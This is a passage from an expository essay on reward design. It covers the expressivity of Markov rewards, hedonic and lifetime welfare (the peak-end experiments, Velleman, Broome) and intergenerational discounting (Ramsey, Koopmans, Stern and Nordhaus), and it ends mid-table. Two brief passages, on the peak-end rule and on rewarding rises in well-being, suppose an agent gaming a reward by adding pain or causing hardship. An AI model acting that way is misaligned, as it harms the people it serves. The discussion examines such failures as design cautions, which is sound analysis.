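Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that either returns a suitable reward or shows that none exists, so a designer doesn't need to find a proof like the one about the cloths for each new task. It first computes each policy's discounted visits, such as the 5.26 and 4.74 above. A policy's value is the sum of these visits, each multiplied by its reward, so requiring one policy to have a higher value than another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard technique, can solve many such inequalities together.

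The algorithm requires all acceptable policies to have equal value and to beat the unacceptable ones by a gap ε (epsilon), which it tries to make as large as possible. For the cloths, the conditions are:

V(red, blue) = V(blue, red)
V(red, red) + ε ≤ V(red, blue)
V(blue, blue) + ε ≤ V(red, blue)

Adding the last two conditions and using the equal totals from before gives 2ε ≤ 0. The gap ε can't be positive, so no such reward function exists.

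Comparing every pair of policies would take far too long in a larger world. Twenty states and three actions give about 3.5 billion policies. The algorithm checks only the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state, and one acceptable policy has just forty of these neighbors. This is enough because any policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal. If the starting policy is unacceptable, the last unacceptable policy before an acceptable one is a neighbor, and it is no worse than the starting policy. So if the acceptable policies beat all their neighbors, they also beat every other unacceptable policy.

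Similar programs handle the two kinds of partial order. Their running time grows only polynomially with the number of comparisons, but that number can be enormous if the designer wants to rank every policy.

The method also requires that rewards can take any numerical value. When only a fixed list of values is available, such as 0 and 1, Abel and colleagues prove that deciding whether a reward fits a partial order on policies is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof converts logic puzzles into reward design problems. Each true-or-false variable becomes two end states, one for "true" and one for "false". An action leads to either with equal probability, and the designer ranks it strictly between a policy worth 0 and a policy worth 1, so exactly one of the two end states must have a reward of 1. A clause such as "at least one of these three statements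 is true" becomes an action that leads to three end states with equal probability and must be worth more than 0. Any rewards that fit the ranking then give a solution to the puzzle.

### One task in two buildings

So far the designer has known the environment exactly. Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a reward that works in each of two environments, but no single reward that works in both. In a version of their example, a robot has two buttons and is equally likely to start in the east or west room of a building. It should press button 1 in the east room and button 2 in the west room.

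In the first building, button 1 keeps the robot where it is and button 2 takes it to the other room. A robot that follows the instruction ends up in the east room and stays there, so a reward of 1 for being in the east room and −1 for the west room expresses the task. In the second building, the buttons have the opposite effects. The same instruction takes the robot to the west room, so the rewards have to be reversed, and no single assignment of rewards to rooms works in both buildings.

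Abel and colleagues take this to mean that a designer must know precisely which environment the agent will inhabit. Their proof covers only rewards attached to states, though they suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that also depend on actions. In this example, a reward of 1 for each correct button press would solve the problem in both buildings, but the designer would again be prescribing the behavior instead of describing a desirable result. When one reward does suit several environments, the designer can find it by putting the inequalities from all of them into the same linear program.

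### How often a reward exists

Abel and colleagues ran their algorithm on random tasks to see whether such failures are rare. By default, the world had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly drawn transitions. For each setting they tested, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and recorded the share for which a reward existed.

In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets of acceptable policies. Clearly more sets had a reward under the looser reading than under the strict one. The share of sets with a reward fell as the sets grew larger, and it fell especially sharply when the acceptable policies were made less alike. The example of the cloths suggests a reason. The more states in which two acceptable policies differ, the more combinations of them a reward must also favor, and the designer may have ruled those combinations out.

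Abel and colleagues caution that these trends may depend on the worlds they chose. People also don't choose their instructions at random from all possible sets of policies. The results are good evidence that the failures extend beyond a few contrived puzzles, but the share of random policy sets that a reward function can express is a poor estimate of the share of human wishes it can express.

The second experiment, in the grid with the fire, compared a reward built from two cautious policies with the usual reward. At each step the robot had a 35% chance of slipping sideways. Next to the fire, the two acceptable policies steered at right angles to the obvious route and relied on slips to make progress. The researchers ran Q-learning, which estimates the return from each action in each state, 50 times with each reward. Each run lasted 250 episodes of ten steps. After each episode they measured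 how closely the learned policy matched the nearer of the two acceptable ones.

With the usual reward, Q-learning learned more slowly, and its score, which measured closeness to the cautious policies, leveled off slightly short of a match. That gap was to be expected, since the usual reward makes somewhat different policies optimal. Abel and colleagues say that neither set of policies is necessarily better.

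### Adding the last move to the state

Bowling and colleagues trace the two kinds of counterexample to different conditions. The example with the unreachable state conflicts with their assumption that policies with identical histories are equally good. The cloth example satisfies that assumption but violates the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, for the same reason as the wish for variety at dinner. The better color for the bathroom, red or blue, is the one not already used in the kitchen. On the grid, after a move right or up, another move in the same direction is better than switching to the other direction.

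State augmentation fixes this. If the state includes the last cloth used, the owner can give a reward of 1 whenever the robot changes cloths. If it includes the robot's last move, she can give 1 for each repetition and 0 for each turn, so that going straight earns the most. On a grid of 100 cells, this gives at most 500 states, because each cell can be paired with any of four last moves or with no move yet. The new task is slightly more permissive than the original, since the robot may go right from one starting cell and up from another, which none of the four original policies did. Most people who gave the instruction would probably accept this.

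*Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) develops this kind of repair. According to Bowling and colleagues, the paper's simple procedure for constructing a state resolves the two-state example. The procedure draws on the idea of a reward bundle, in which a finite-state machine (a device with a fixed number of internal settings) keeps track of whatever the reward depends on.

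It also matters whether the robot can see the record of its last move. A robot needs no memory to carry out "always right", but if only the designer knows the last move, the same action in the same cell will seem to the robot to earn 1 at some times and 0 at others. Q-learning keeps one estimate for each action in each state, so it would average over the two cases.

A designer may not realize that the state is missing information. Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, suggest using their algorithms as a test. If they find no reward that expresses a task, the state may lack information the task needs. The test doesn't identify what is missing, and recording everything is rarely practical. Recording enough for "keep going in the same direction" multiplies the number of states by at most five, but "never enter the same cell twice" requires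 a record of every cell visited, and 100 cells allow about 10³⁰ such records.

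## Happiness over a lifetime as a sum of moments

Hedonism, the theory that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain, has nearly the form of a return. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that pleasure and pain determine what people do and show what they ought to do. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would record how much pleasure a person felt as a continuous curve. The person's happiness between two dates would be the area between the curve and the zero line. If the machine took one reading a minute and each reading served as a reward, that area would roughly equal the undiscounted return.

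Economists later used "utility" to mean the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. In *Back to Bentham*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) revived the older meaning and called it experienced utility. They imagine a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. He never remembers the shock, so every morning he is indifferent between them. A reward inferred from his choices would be the same for both toasters, but one based on his experience would be lower for the toaster that shocks him.

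### From moments to a total

Kahneman and colleagues start from instant utility, which is how good or bad a moment feels. They need to know which of two moments feels better and which moments are neutral. The neutral point resembles feeling "neither hot nor cold". If someone puts each hand in a pail of warm water, one warmer than the other, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold, so different temperatures can produce the same neutral experience.

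A record of instant utility over an episode is a profile, and two profiles can follow one another to make a longer one. Four axioms describe how the total utility of a profile depends on its moments, and each corresponds to a feature of the return:

| Axiom | What it requires | Feature of the return |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral stretches | Adding a neutral stretch leaves the total unchanged | Neutral moments have a reward of 0, and γ is 1 |
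| Monotonicity in instant utility | Making a moment feel better never lowers the total | The reward never falls as the feeling improves |
| Monotonicity in total utility | Replacing part of a profile with a better part improves the whole | Each part counts independently of the rest |
| Cardinality | Raising two profiles by the same amount for the same time never changes which is better | The reward is proportional to the feeling |

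The axiom about neutral stretches rules out discounting, because adding a neutral hour before a pleasant one delays the pleasant hour, and a discount would then reduce its value. The sum stays finite without a discount because a life ends.

Kahneman and colleagues prove that the first three axioms in the table hold if and only if each level of feeling can be assigned a number, with 0 for neutral, so that adding these numbers over time ranks the profiles correctly. The numbers are unique except for their unit. If cardinality replaces monotonicity in total utility, the instant utilities can serve as rewards without conversion. In both versions, the ranking depends on the total time spent at each level, not on the order of moments.

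These axioms apply to feelings, not to activities. A person's preference between a strenuous walk and a book in the afternoon depends on whether they played tennis or sat at a computer that morning. A reward for activities would therefore need a record of the morning, as it did for the fish and meat dinners. A reward for feelings needs no such record if the measurement of the afternoon already reflects any tiredness. *Back to Kahneman* argues that it may be hard to find episodes that are fully independent of other episodes and whose measured utility captures everything relevant.

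The axioms also don't cover chance, so ranking policies by expected return requires the further assumption that the best gamble is the one with the highest expected total. Broome (1992) calls this assumption Bernoulli's hypothesis and defends it by linking judgments about uncertain prospects to judgments about how goodness adds up across people and times.

Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, measures happiness moment by moment but defines a person's happiness over a period as the average of those moments, not the total. Forty years at a level of 8 have a higher average than eighty years at 7, but a smaller total (320 rather than 560).

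### What people remember of an episode

People don't seem to judge a past experience by adding up its moments. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the temperature rose to 15°C. Most found the last 30 seconds less painful but still unpleasant.

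The researchers then asked each student which trial to repeat. Of the 32 students, 22 chose the longer one, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. Among the 21 students whose discomfort had clearly fallen toward the end, 17 chose the longer trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a second experiment, without ratings during the trials, 24 of 37 chose the longer trial.

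The peak-end rule, which averages the ratings of the most intense moment and the last one, predicts this pattern. Kahneman and colleagues describe participants in an earlier study who saw another person's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes, and judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. The extra rating raises the sum from 15 to 19 but lowers the peak-end average from 8 to 6.

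The rule also implies duration neglect, meaning that an episode's length has little effect on how people evaluate it. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed participants short and long versions of pleasant and unpleasant films. The peak-end average correlated with later ratings at 0.77 for the pleasant films and 0.69 for the unpleasant ones. With this average held constant, the correlation between duration and ratings was close to zero.

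In a more realistic test at a Toronto hospital, patients undergoing a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, reported their discomfort every minute. The procedures averaged 23 minutes and varied widely in length, but duration correlated at only 0.03 with how patients later rated the whole experience. Those ratings correlated at 0.67 with the peak-end average.

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) then tested whether a better ending would improve patients' memory of the procedure. It randomly assigned 682 patients to the usual procedure or to one in which the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. On ten-point scales, the second group reported less pain at the end (1.7 against 2.5) and rated the experience overall as less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9).

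The effect on behavior is less certain. Over about five years, 53% of patients with the modified procedure returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for medical history, the reason for the examination and its findings. The trial also gives mixed support to the peak-end rule. Average pain correlated more strongly with the patients' ratings (0.56) than peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33) alone. Duration again correlated only weakly with the ratings (0.10).

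Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, combined many such studies and found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effect of duration. However, the peak-end effect weakens after several weeks, according to the evidence reviewed in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*. When people rate a whole day, the best predictor of their rating is the average of their feelings weighted by how long each lasted, and the end of the day hardly matters.

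Someone designing a reward has to choose between the two measures. The peak-end rule can be written as a return if the state records the worst moment so far and the reward comes at the end, but an agent could then increase its return by adding mild pain to the end of a procedure. A reward based on minute-by-minute readings would penalize the extra pain. Armitage (2025) objects in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak-End Rule* that doctors who prolong a procedure this way without telling the patient fail to respect the patient's autonomy, but that telling the patient might destroy the effect.

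These experiments measure how people evaluate an episode afterward, which may differ from how good it was for them. Kahneman and colleagues regard choosing the longer cold-water trial as a mistake and doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept a hand in the water. When participants in other experiments compared such episodes side by side, they almost always chose the one with less pain. Duration neglect therefore seems to be a preference that people abandon on reflection.

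But this doesn't establish that welfare is a sum. The judgment that extra pain makes an episode worse follows from just two of the axioms, the one about neutral stretches and the one about monotonicity in instant utility. Someone can accept both and still deny that each part of a life counts independently of the rest.

### Lives that improve and lives that decline

Velleman, in *Well-Being and Time*, denies that well-being over a lifetime is the sum of well-being at each moment. He describes one life that begins with deprivation and struggle and ends with success and a peaceful retirement, and another that begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in misery. Even if both contain the same amount of momentary well-being, he thinks most people would consider the improving life better. Dorsey (2015) calls this view the shape of a life hypothesis.

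Suppose each life has three periods, with well-being of 1, 2 and 3 in the improving life and 3, 2 and 1 in the declining one. Both sums are 6. With a discount factor γ, the returns are:

Improving: 1 + 2γ + 3γ²
Declining: 3 + 2γ + γ²

The declining life's return is higher by 2 − 2γ², which is positive for every discount factor γ below 1. At γ = 0.9, the declining life has a return of 5.61 and the improving life 5.23. Without discounting, the two lives have equal returns, so the sum doesn't represent the preference for improvement, and any constant discount reverses that preference.

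A γ above 1 would favor the improving life, but for the wrong reason, according to Velleman. He imagines offering a politician ten years of success, either in his thirties or in his fifties, with no other details. The politician would probably not care which, unless he learned that the later success was the culmination of a long struggle or that the earlier one came before a collapse. The philosopher Michael Slote had explained the preference for an improving life by giving more weight to goods that come late in life. Velleman thinks that later events matter because they can change the meaning of earlier ones.

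Years of political toil might end with an election victory or with a lottery win and early retirement. The politician could be equally well off at every moment in both cases, but only the victory would make the struggle worthwhile. Similarly, a troubled marriage that grows into a happy one differs from a troubled marriage followed by a happy second one. If Velleman is right, two lives can have the same levels of well-being over time, such as 1, 2, 3, and still differ in value, so no formula that uses only these numbers and their order can measure the value of a life.

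One reply is that people tacitly assume the two lives feel different. They may imagine that misery is worse in old age than in childhood, or that a politician enjoys an earned success more. Velleman doubts this because people asked to explain their preference would more likely say that an improving life is simply better. He also notes that no reader of a biography counts a happy childhood as fifteen years of credit that later misfortunes can only reduce. A different chapter, also titled *Well-Being and Time*, defends adding up moments. It holds that no period of life matters less than another and that a life's story matters only when it affects experience.

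*A new well-being atomism* defends a more flexible view, in which the value of a life depends only on the value of its moments, but a moment's value can depend on its relations to other moments. The election victory could then be worth more to the politician at the time than the lottery win. The value of a life is still the sum of the values of its moments, but we can no longer find the reward for a moment by measuring how it feels.

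### Separability of times

The philosopher John Broome approaches the same issue through the value of long lives. In *The value of living longer*, he calls times separable if everyone's well-being at each time can be valued without knowing about other times, and if these "snapshot" values together determine the value of the whole. He points out in *Population, separability, and discounting* that the usual kind of discounting also relies on separability, because there must be a value at each time to discount.

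His counterexample compares two countries. Each always has two inhabitants, all equally well off, but people in one country live twice as long as people in the other. At any moment the two countries look identical, so if times are separable, the countries are equally good. But if it is better for people to live longer, times are not separable.

Some defenders accept that the countries are equally good. On this view, which Broome calls separatism, a long life is no better than several short ones that fill the same time at the same level of wellbeing. He finds this implausible but notes that Derek Parfit's arguments that personal identity doesn't matter could support it.

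Others might count a person's lifespan as part of their well-being at every moment. Broome calls this dispersing the value of longevity, and he gives a case in which it fails. Two countries each have two inhabitants at any time. In the first, both live for two years. In the second, one lives for three years and the other for one. The lifespans add up to four years in every snapshot, so the countries still tie. But twelve years of living are divided among six people in the first country and eight in the second. Longer-lived people appear in more snapshots, so their long lives are counted more often.

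Broome's later book, *Weighing Lives*, suggests a repair. According to Cullity's (2005) review, Broome adds up the well-being in each life, subtracts a fixed amount per person, and then adds the results. The fixed amount is the level of lifetime well-being at which adding a person to the population is neither better nor worse. As a reward, this is the sum of everyone's current well-being minus the fixed amount for each birth. If each year is worth 1 and the fixed amount is 0.5, twelve years of living are worth 12 − 3 = 9 in the first country and 12 − 4 = 8 in the second. Births can't be identified from current well-being alone, but they can be if the state also records who was alive a moment ago.

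Within a single life, Broome adds up well-being at different times, though only as what he calls a default theory. Cullity objects that Nelson Mandela's life was better for Mandela because it triumphed over adversity, so his bad years in prison contributed something that his low well-being at the time doesn't reflect. Broome allows that completing a project can make a person's earlier work on it good for them when they did it. If the same applies to Mandela, prison was not really bad for him while he was there, which Cullity finds hard to accept.

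### What the reward has to remember

If the shape of a life matters, a designer can add the relevant part of the past to the state. The simplest record is the level of well-being in the previous period. If the reward is current well-being plus half the change from the previous period, an improving life with well-being levels of 1, 2 and 3 earns 1 + 2.5 + 3.5 = 7, and a declining life with levels of 3, 2 and 1 earns 3 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 5.

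This reward captures less than it seems to, because rises and falls cancel. The extra reward over a whole life is half the difference between the last period and the first, so a person who suffers a setback and recovers gets no credit for recovering. Rewarding rises without penalizing falls creates a worse problem, because it gives the agent a reason to cause hardship in order to end it. For example, if every rise earned a bonus of 1.5 times its size, a life of 3, 1, 3 would score 7 + 3 = 10, while a life of 3, 3, 3 would score 9.

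Fletcher, in *All's Well That Ends Well*, proposes that well-being at the end of life counts for more than well-being at any other time. To represent this, the state only has to indicate whether the current period is the last, with no memory of earlier periods. If the last period counts double, the improving life scores 9 and the declining life 7.

Handling Velleman's examples requires a much richer record, including what the person was trying to do, how much effort it took and whether that effort led to the success. The reward function could then add a bonus when the politician wins the election but not when he wins the lottery. The rewards for the hard years wouldn't have to change, because without discounting a bonus adds the same amount to the total whenever it comes.

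Bowling and colleagues' method of rewarding each change in a history's worth always works if the record of that history is complete. But this is a form of dispersion, and Broome warns that dispersing a value arbitrarily is pointless if one has to know the total first. The designer would be judging a whole life and then dividing its value into rewards, rather than adding up its moments to find out how good it is.

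Velleman also suggests that some bad turns in a life's story may be impossible to compensate for with any amount of momentary well-being. A single sum can represent this if there is a limit to how much momentary well-being can add to the total. Without such a limit, the designer may need separate scores in strict order of priority.

### Desires and objective lists

Under other theories of well-being, the reward would have to measure something other than pleasure. Objective list theories hold that some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The reward would combine how much of each good a person has at each moment. This approach works better for health than for achievement, which may take decades and have no obvious level on a given day.

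Surveys often ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) argues that theories that equate well-being with this judgment are a kind of desire theory, concerned with what people want for their lives as a whole. Such ratings are hard to use as rewards because each one may already take the past into account. If someone's happy childhood raises every rating they give as an adult, adding up the ratings counts that childhood many times.

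Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. For a desire about the present, such as wanting to be warm, the reward can reflect whether the desire is satisfied and how strong it is. Rewards for desires about distant times are harder to assign to a moment. Suppose a woman of twenty wants to publish a novel by the age of forty, and she succeeds. If the reward belongs to her twenties, when she had the desire, it depends on later events and can't be calculated from the past alone. Velleman also finds it odd to say that someone's deprived youth wasn't so bad because the hopes they had then came true later.

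If the reward arrives with the novel, the state has to record her earlier desires, and the designer has to decide whether desires she has given up still count. She might lose interest in writing at thirty and take up gardening. If abandoned desires don't count, an agent can increase her total by replacing difficult ambitions with easy ones. If they do count, the agent may have to pursue a novel she no longer wants to write. A wish for the novel to stay in print after her death raises a further problem, because its reward would arrive when she has no moments left to improve.

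*Welfare over Time and the Case for Holism* (2012) argues that theories that add up satisfied desires or achieved aims sometimes give implausible verdicts about well-being over time. Velleman would say that the woman who keeps her ambition and fulfills it may have a better life than the one who replaces it, even if both are equally well off every day. On his view, her life would be better because she pursued an ambition and saw it rewarded, so the state must again include her efforts and their results.

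## Welfare across generations and the choice of discount factor

Generations may follow one another forever, unlike the moments of a single life. A return can represent their welfare if each time step is a generation and each reward is that generation's average welfare. Without a discount, a world where every generation has a welfare of 1 and a world where every generation has 2 both have an infinite return, so the sum can't rank them. A discount factor below 1 makes both returns finite, but it gives people less weight the later they live.

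### Ramsey's objection

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. He asked how much a nation should save if it lasts forever and has a constant population. To avoid an infinite sum, he assumed a highest attainable level of welfare, which he called Bliss, and added up how far each period falls short of it. If Bliss is 8, the path 5, 7, 8, 8, ... falls short by 3 + 1 = 4 and the path 6, 6, 7, 8, 8, ... by 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so the first is better. The equivalent reward function is welfare minus 8, with a discount factor γ of 1.

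The method works only if the nation reaches Bliss or approaches it fast enough, and it requires early generations to save a lot. Ramsey's rule is that the amount saved, multiplied by the welfare that one more pound of spending would add, must equal the shortfall from Bliss. In his illustration, a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300. Spending the other £200 gives the family a welfare of 3, which is 5 short of Bliss. One more pound of spending would add about 1/60, and 300 × 1/60 is 5. Ramsey acknowledged that this is far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

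### Koopmans's axioms

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, started from conditions on how to rank infinite streams and found that they imply impatience. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, summarizes a later version with five axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Continuity | A small enough change to every generation's level never reverses a strict preference |
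| Sensitivity | The first generation's level sometimes makes a difference |
| Independence | Trade-offs between the first two generations don't depend on later ones, and trade-offs among later generations don't depend on the first |
| Stationarity | If two streams begin with the same level, dropping it and moving everything else one step earlier doesn't change their ranking |
| Monotonicity | A stream is at least as good as another if no generation has less |

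Koopmans proved that any complete ranking with these properties is a discounted sum with a single γ strictly between 0 and 1. Stationarity makes γ the same at every step. γ can't be 1 because, without a discount, the stream (0, ε, ε, ...) is infinitely better than (1, 0, 0, ...) for any positive ε but worse when ε is 0, and this jump violates continuity. At γ = 0.99, the stream (0, ε, ε, ...) is worth 99ε, so it is better only if ε is above about 0.0101.

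Independence is the most doubtful axiom, and Koopmans treated it as a simplification. Lauwers gives an example from Geir Asheim of a pair of preferences that independence rules out. Someone might prefer (0, 0.75, 1, 1, ...) to (0.25, 0.25, 1, 1, ...) because the first two generations have more in total and neither is richer than those that follow. If all later generations have 0.25 instead of 1, the same person might prefer 0.25 for everyone, since the 0.75 would now go to the richest generation.

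Even with a discount, the sum can be infinite. If welfare grows by 2% per generation and γ is 0.99, each term is 1.02 × 0.99 = 1.0098 times the one before. *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) points out that Koopmans's axioms tacitly require welfare to have an upper limit, and removes this restriction by ranking only streams with a finite discounted sum.

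### Equal treatment and improvements

Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, proved that no complete and continuous ranking of infinite welfare streams satisfies both equal treatment and the Pareto principle, a result he credited to Yaari. Equal treatment means that a stream stays equally good if two generations swap welfare levels. The Pareto principle means that one stream is better than another if at least one generation is better off and none is worse off.

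The conflict appears in a stream where the first generation has a welfare of 0 and every fraction from 0 to 1 occurs somewhere among the later generations. Raising the first generation to 1 must be an improvement, but reshuffling the existing welfare levels gives nearly the same stream. The first generation gets the level of a later one at 1, that one gets the level of another at 0.99, and so on, until the generation at 0.01 gets the original 0. The first generation now has 1, and a hundred others have each lost 0.01. By equal treatment, the reshuffled stream is exactly as good as the original. Smaller steps make the losses as small as we like, so continuity implies that raising the first generation to 1 is no improvement.

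In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped continuity and required only that each stream get a number, with higher numbers for better streams. This is impossible too. We can label each generation with a different fraction between 0 and 1 so that every fraction is used. For any real number r in that range, let S(r) be the stream in which generations with labels below r have welfare 1 and the others have 0. Raising one more generation to 1 makes the stream better, so there is a gap between the numbers for the two streams. If s is larger than r, S(s) has infinitely many more generations at 1 than S(r). By equal treatment, it doesn't matter which extra generation was raised in S(r), so S(s) is better than even the improved version of S(r), and the gap for s lies entirely above the gap for r. Every real number between 0 and 1 therefore needs a separate gap, and each gap contains a different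 fraction. This is impossible because there are more real numbers in that range than fractions.

A complete ranking that satisfies both principles exists if the ranking doesn't have to assign numbers to streams, but Lauwers and William Zame showed that nobody can describe one explicitly. A designer who wants a usable rule must therefore accept some unequal treatment, ignore some improvements or leave some pairs of streams unranked.

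### Stern, Nordhaus and one percentage point

At γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away has a weight of 0.0066, so it must be about 150 times larger than a reward now to count as much. Economists usually express the discount as a yearly rate of pure time preference, δ (delta), where γ = 1/(1 + δ):

| Years ahead | Weight at δ = 0.1% | Weight at δ = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 98% | 69% |
| 100 | 90% | 23% |
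| 200 | 82% | 5% |
| 500 | 61% | 0.06% |

In 2006 the British government published a review of the economics of climate change, led by the economist Nicholas Stern. The review discounted future welfare at 0.1% a year and estimated that inaction would cost the equivalent of at least 5% of world output every year, possibly 20% or more. It called for rapid cuts in emissions.

Nordhaus (2006) replied in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* that these conclusions depend decisively on the near-zero rate. In one of the review's scenarios, average losses are below 1% of output in 2050, 2.9% in 2100 and 13.8% in 2200, yet the review converts them to an average loss of 14.4% "now and forever". Nordhaus imagines that scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will cost 0.01% of output every year from 2200. By the review's method, it would be worth giving up 15% of the world's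 consumption today, about $7 trillion, to remove it, which he considers absurd. If the wrinkle reduces welfare by the same amount every year, starting 200 years from now, raising δ from 0.1% to 1.5% cuts its total discounted harm by a factor of about 240.

The rate also strongly affects what polluters should pay. According to Resources' *Ethics and Discounting Global Warming Damages*, the review implied a price of about $85 per ton of carbon dioxide, while much of the earlier work based on market interest rates gave well under $20. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* (2025) finds that raising the rate of pure time preference by one percentage point lowers the estimated damage by $112 per ton of carbon, or about $31 per ton of carbon dioxide.

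Treating generations equally is compatible with discounting future money. *Values in Time Discounting* gives the discount rate on consumption as δ + η × g, where δ is the discount rate on welfare, g is the growth of consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If g is 2% and η is 1, the rate is 2.1% when δ is 0.1% and 3.5% when δ is 1.5%. In a reward function, η belongs in the rule that turns consumption into welfare, while δ determines the discount factor γ.

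This distinction also matters for the objection that equal treatment demands too much saving. The Cato Institute (2006) quotes the economist Partha Dasgupta, who calculated that a 0.1% rate and a 4% return on investment would require people to save 97.5% of output. In the standard simple model, the share to save is (4 − 0.1)/(4 × η), which is 97.5% when η is 1 but about 49% when η is 2. Raising η reflects more concern for poorer generations, here the earlier ones, so it lowers the required saving without giving anyone less weight for being born later. The objection still has some force, since 49% is a lot to save.

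Nordhaus wants δ and η to fit observed interest rates and growth. This makes sense for predicting what people will do, but it doesn't show how much future generations should count. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* (2025) argues that impatience about our own lives doesn't justify discounting the welfare of future generations. Koopmans preferred to treat generations equally in principle but thought the mathematics prevented it. He called it "perhaps a pity, but not a sin" to deny distant generations higher consumption when providing it would require a large sacrifice now.

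### Averages, running totals and deadlines

Even a very small discount can favor a plan that ruins later generations. Lauwers describes a forest that generations can cut lightly forever, with a welfare of 0.25 each. Alternatively, n generations can hold back, with a welfare of 0.1 each, and the next n can cut as much as possible, with a welfare of 1 each. The forest then dies, and every later generation has a welfare of 0. If we scale the discounted sum so that a constant welfare of 0.25 scores 0.25, the destructive plan with n = 79 scores higher, about 0.30, at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.999, its best score is still about 0.30, reached at n ≈ 798.

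Maximizing the long-run average reward favors conserving the forest, because conservation averages 0.25 and destruction 0. However, the long-run average ignores what happens to any finite number of generations. A reward of 0 for a thousand generations followed by 1 forever has the same average as 1 forever, so the misery of those thousand generations makes no difference.

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky proposed adding a term for the long run to the discounted sum, so that neither the present nor the distant future decides everything. Her ranking violates stationarity, and it may leave an agent without a best plan. Suppose a project lowers one generation's welfare by 0.5 and raises every later generation's by 0.004. At γ = 0.99 the discounted later gains total only 0.396, less than the loss, so delaying the project raises the discounted sum. The long-run term, here an average, rises by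 the same amount whenever the project is done. Waiting one more generation is always better, but doing the project late enough is better than never doing it.

The overtaking criterion compares the running totals of two streams and ranks higher the one that is eventually ahead. Bowling and colleagues compare policies similarly. The criterion favors conserving the forest and, unlike the average, counts a gain to a single generation. But as with policies, it can't rank two streams if neither stays ahead. It also still slightly favors earlier welfare. The stream (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) beats (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), although the two differ only in the order within each pair of neighboring generations. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, prove that no assignment of numbers to streams preserves the criterion's ranking. This is a problem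 for learning algorithms that estimate a number for each policy.

A plain sum over a finite horizon ranks every pair of streams and weights everyone before the deadline equally, but gives no weight to anyone after it. Over 158 generations, the destructive plan with n = 79 totals 86.9 and conservation totals 39.5, so the agent uses up the forest exactly at the deadline.

The risk of extinction is a better justification for discounting. *Values in Time Discounting* explains that Stern's 0.1% rate represents the yearly chance of human extinction, with pure time preference set to zero. Later people then count for less only because they may never exist. But using a fixed γ assumes that no one can change this risk. If the agent's choices can affect the probability of extinction, the model must either include extinction as a state or let the discount vary with the transition.

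### Discounts chosen for convergence

Designers of learning programs often choose γ for technical reasons. Many algorithms estimate the value function by applying its recursion repeatedly, and each pass multiplies the largest possible error by γ. After 100 passes, less than 0.003% of the original error can remain at γ = 0.9, but as much as 90% can remain at γ = 0.999. Designers also use discounting for regularization, to limit how closely an agent fits unreliable data. An agent with little experience predicts the distant future badly, and a lower γ makes it rely less on those predictions.

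The discount factor γ that works best in training has no bearing on how much later people matter. The effect of γ also depends on the length of a time step. If a step is one second, γ = 0.99 halves a reward's weight in a little over a minute. In a system that plans day by day, the same setting gives welfare a year ahead a weight of only 2.6%. To avoid discounting future welfare by accident, a designer can train with whatever γ works best and then evaluate the resulting policy using the γ that expresses the actual goal.

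### People who discount at different rates

Suppose a household robot serves two people who count equally, one with a discount factor (γ) of 0.5 and the other with 0.9. Their average weights for the first four steps are 1, 0.7, 0.53 and 0.427. A single γ of 0.7 would match the first two weights but give 0.49 and 0.343 for the next two. No other γ fits either, because a single γ keeps the ratio between successive weights constant, and here the ratio rises. It rises because the weights of the more patient person, whose γ is 0.9, make up a growing share of the average.

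The same happens with an equal mix of the two climate rates, 0.1% and 1.5%. The equivalent constant rate falls from 0.80% over one year to 0.57% over a century and 0.24% over 500 years. *Simple Rules for Climate Policy and Integrated Assessment* mentions such differences between people as one argument for using lower rates over long horizons.

Ramsey saw the difficulty with a changing rate. If people in 1928 applied a higher rate to the first fifty years only, they would compare enjoyments in 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, but people alive in 2000 would use the higher one and abandon the plan. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example with two objectives, work and play. A day of play earns 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work earns 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The combined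 values are:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
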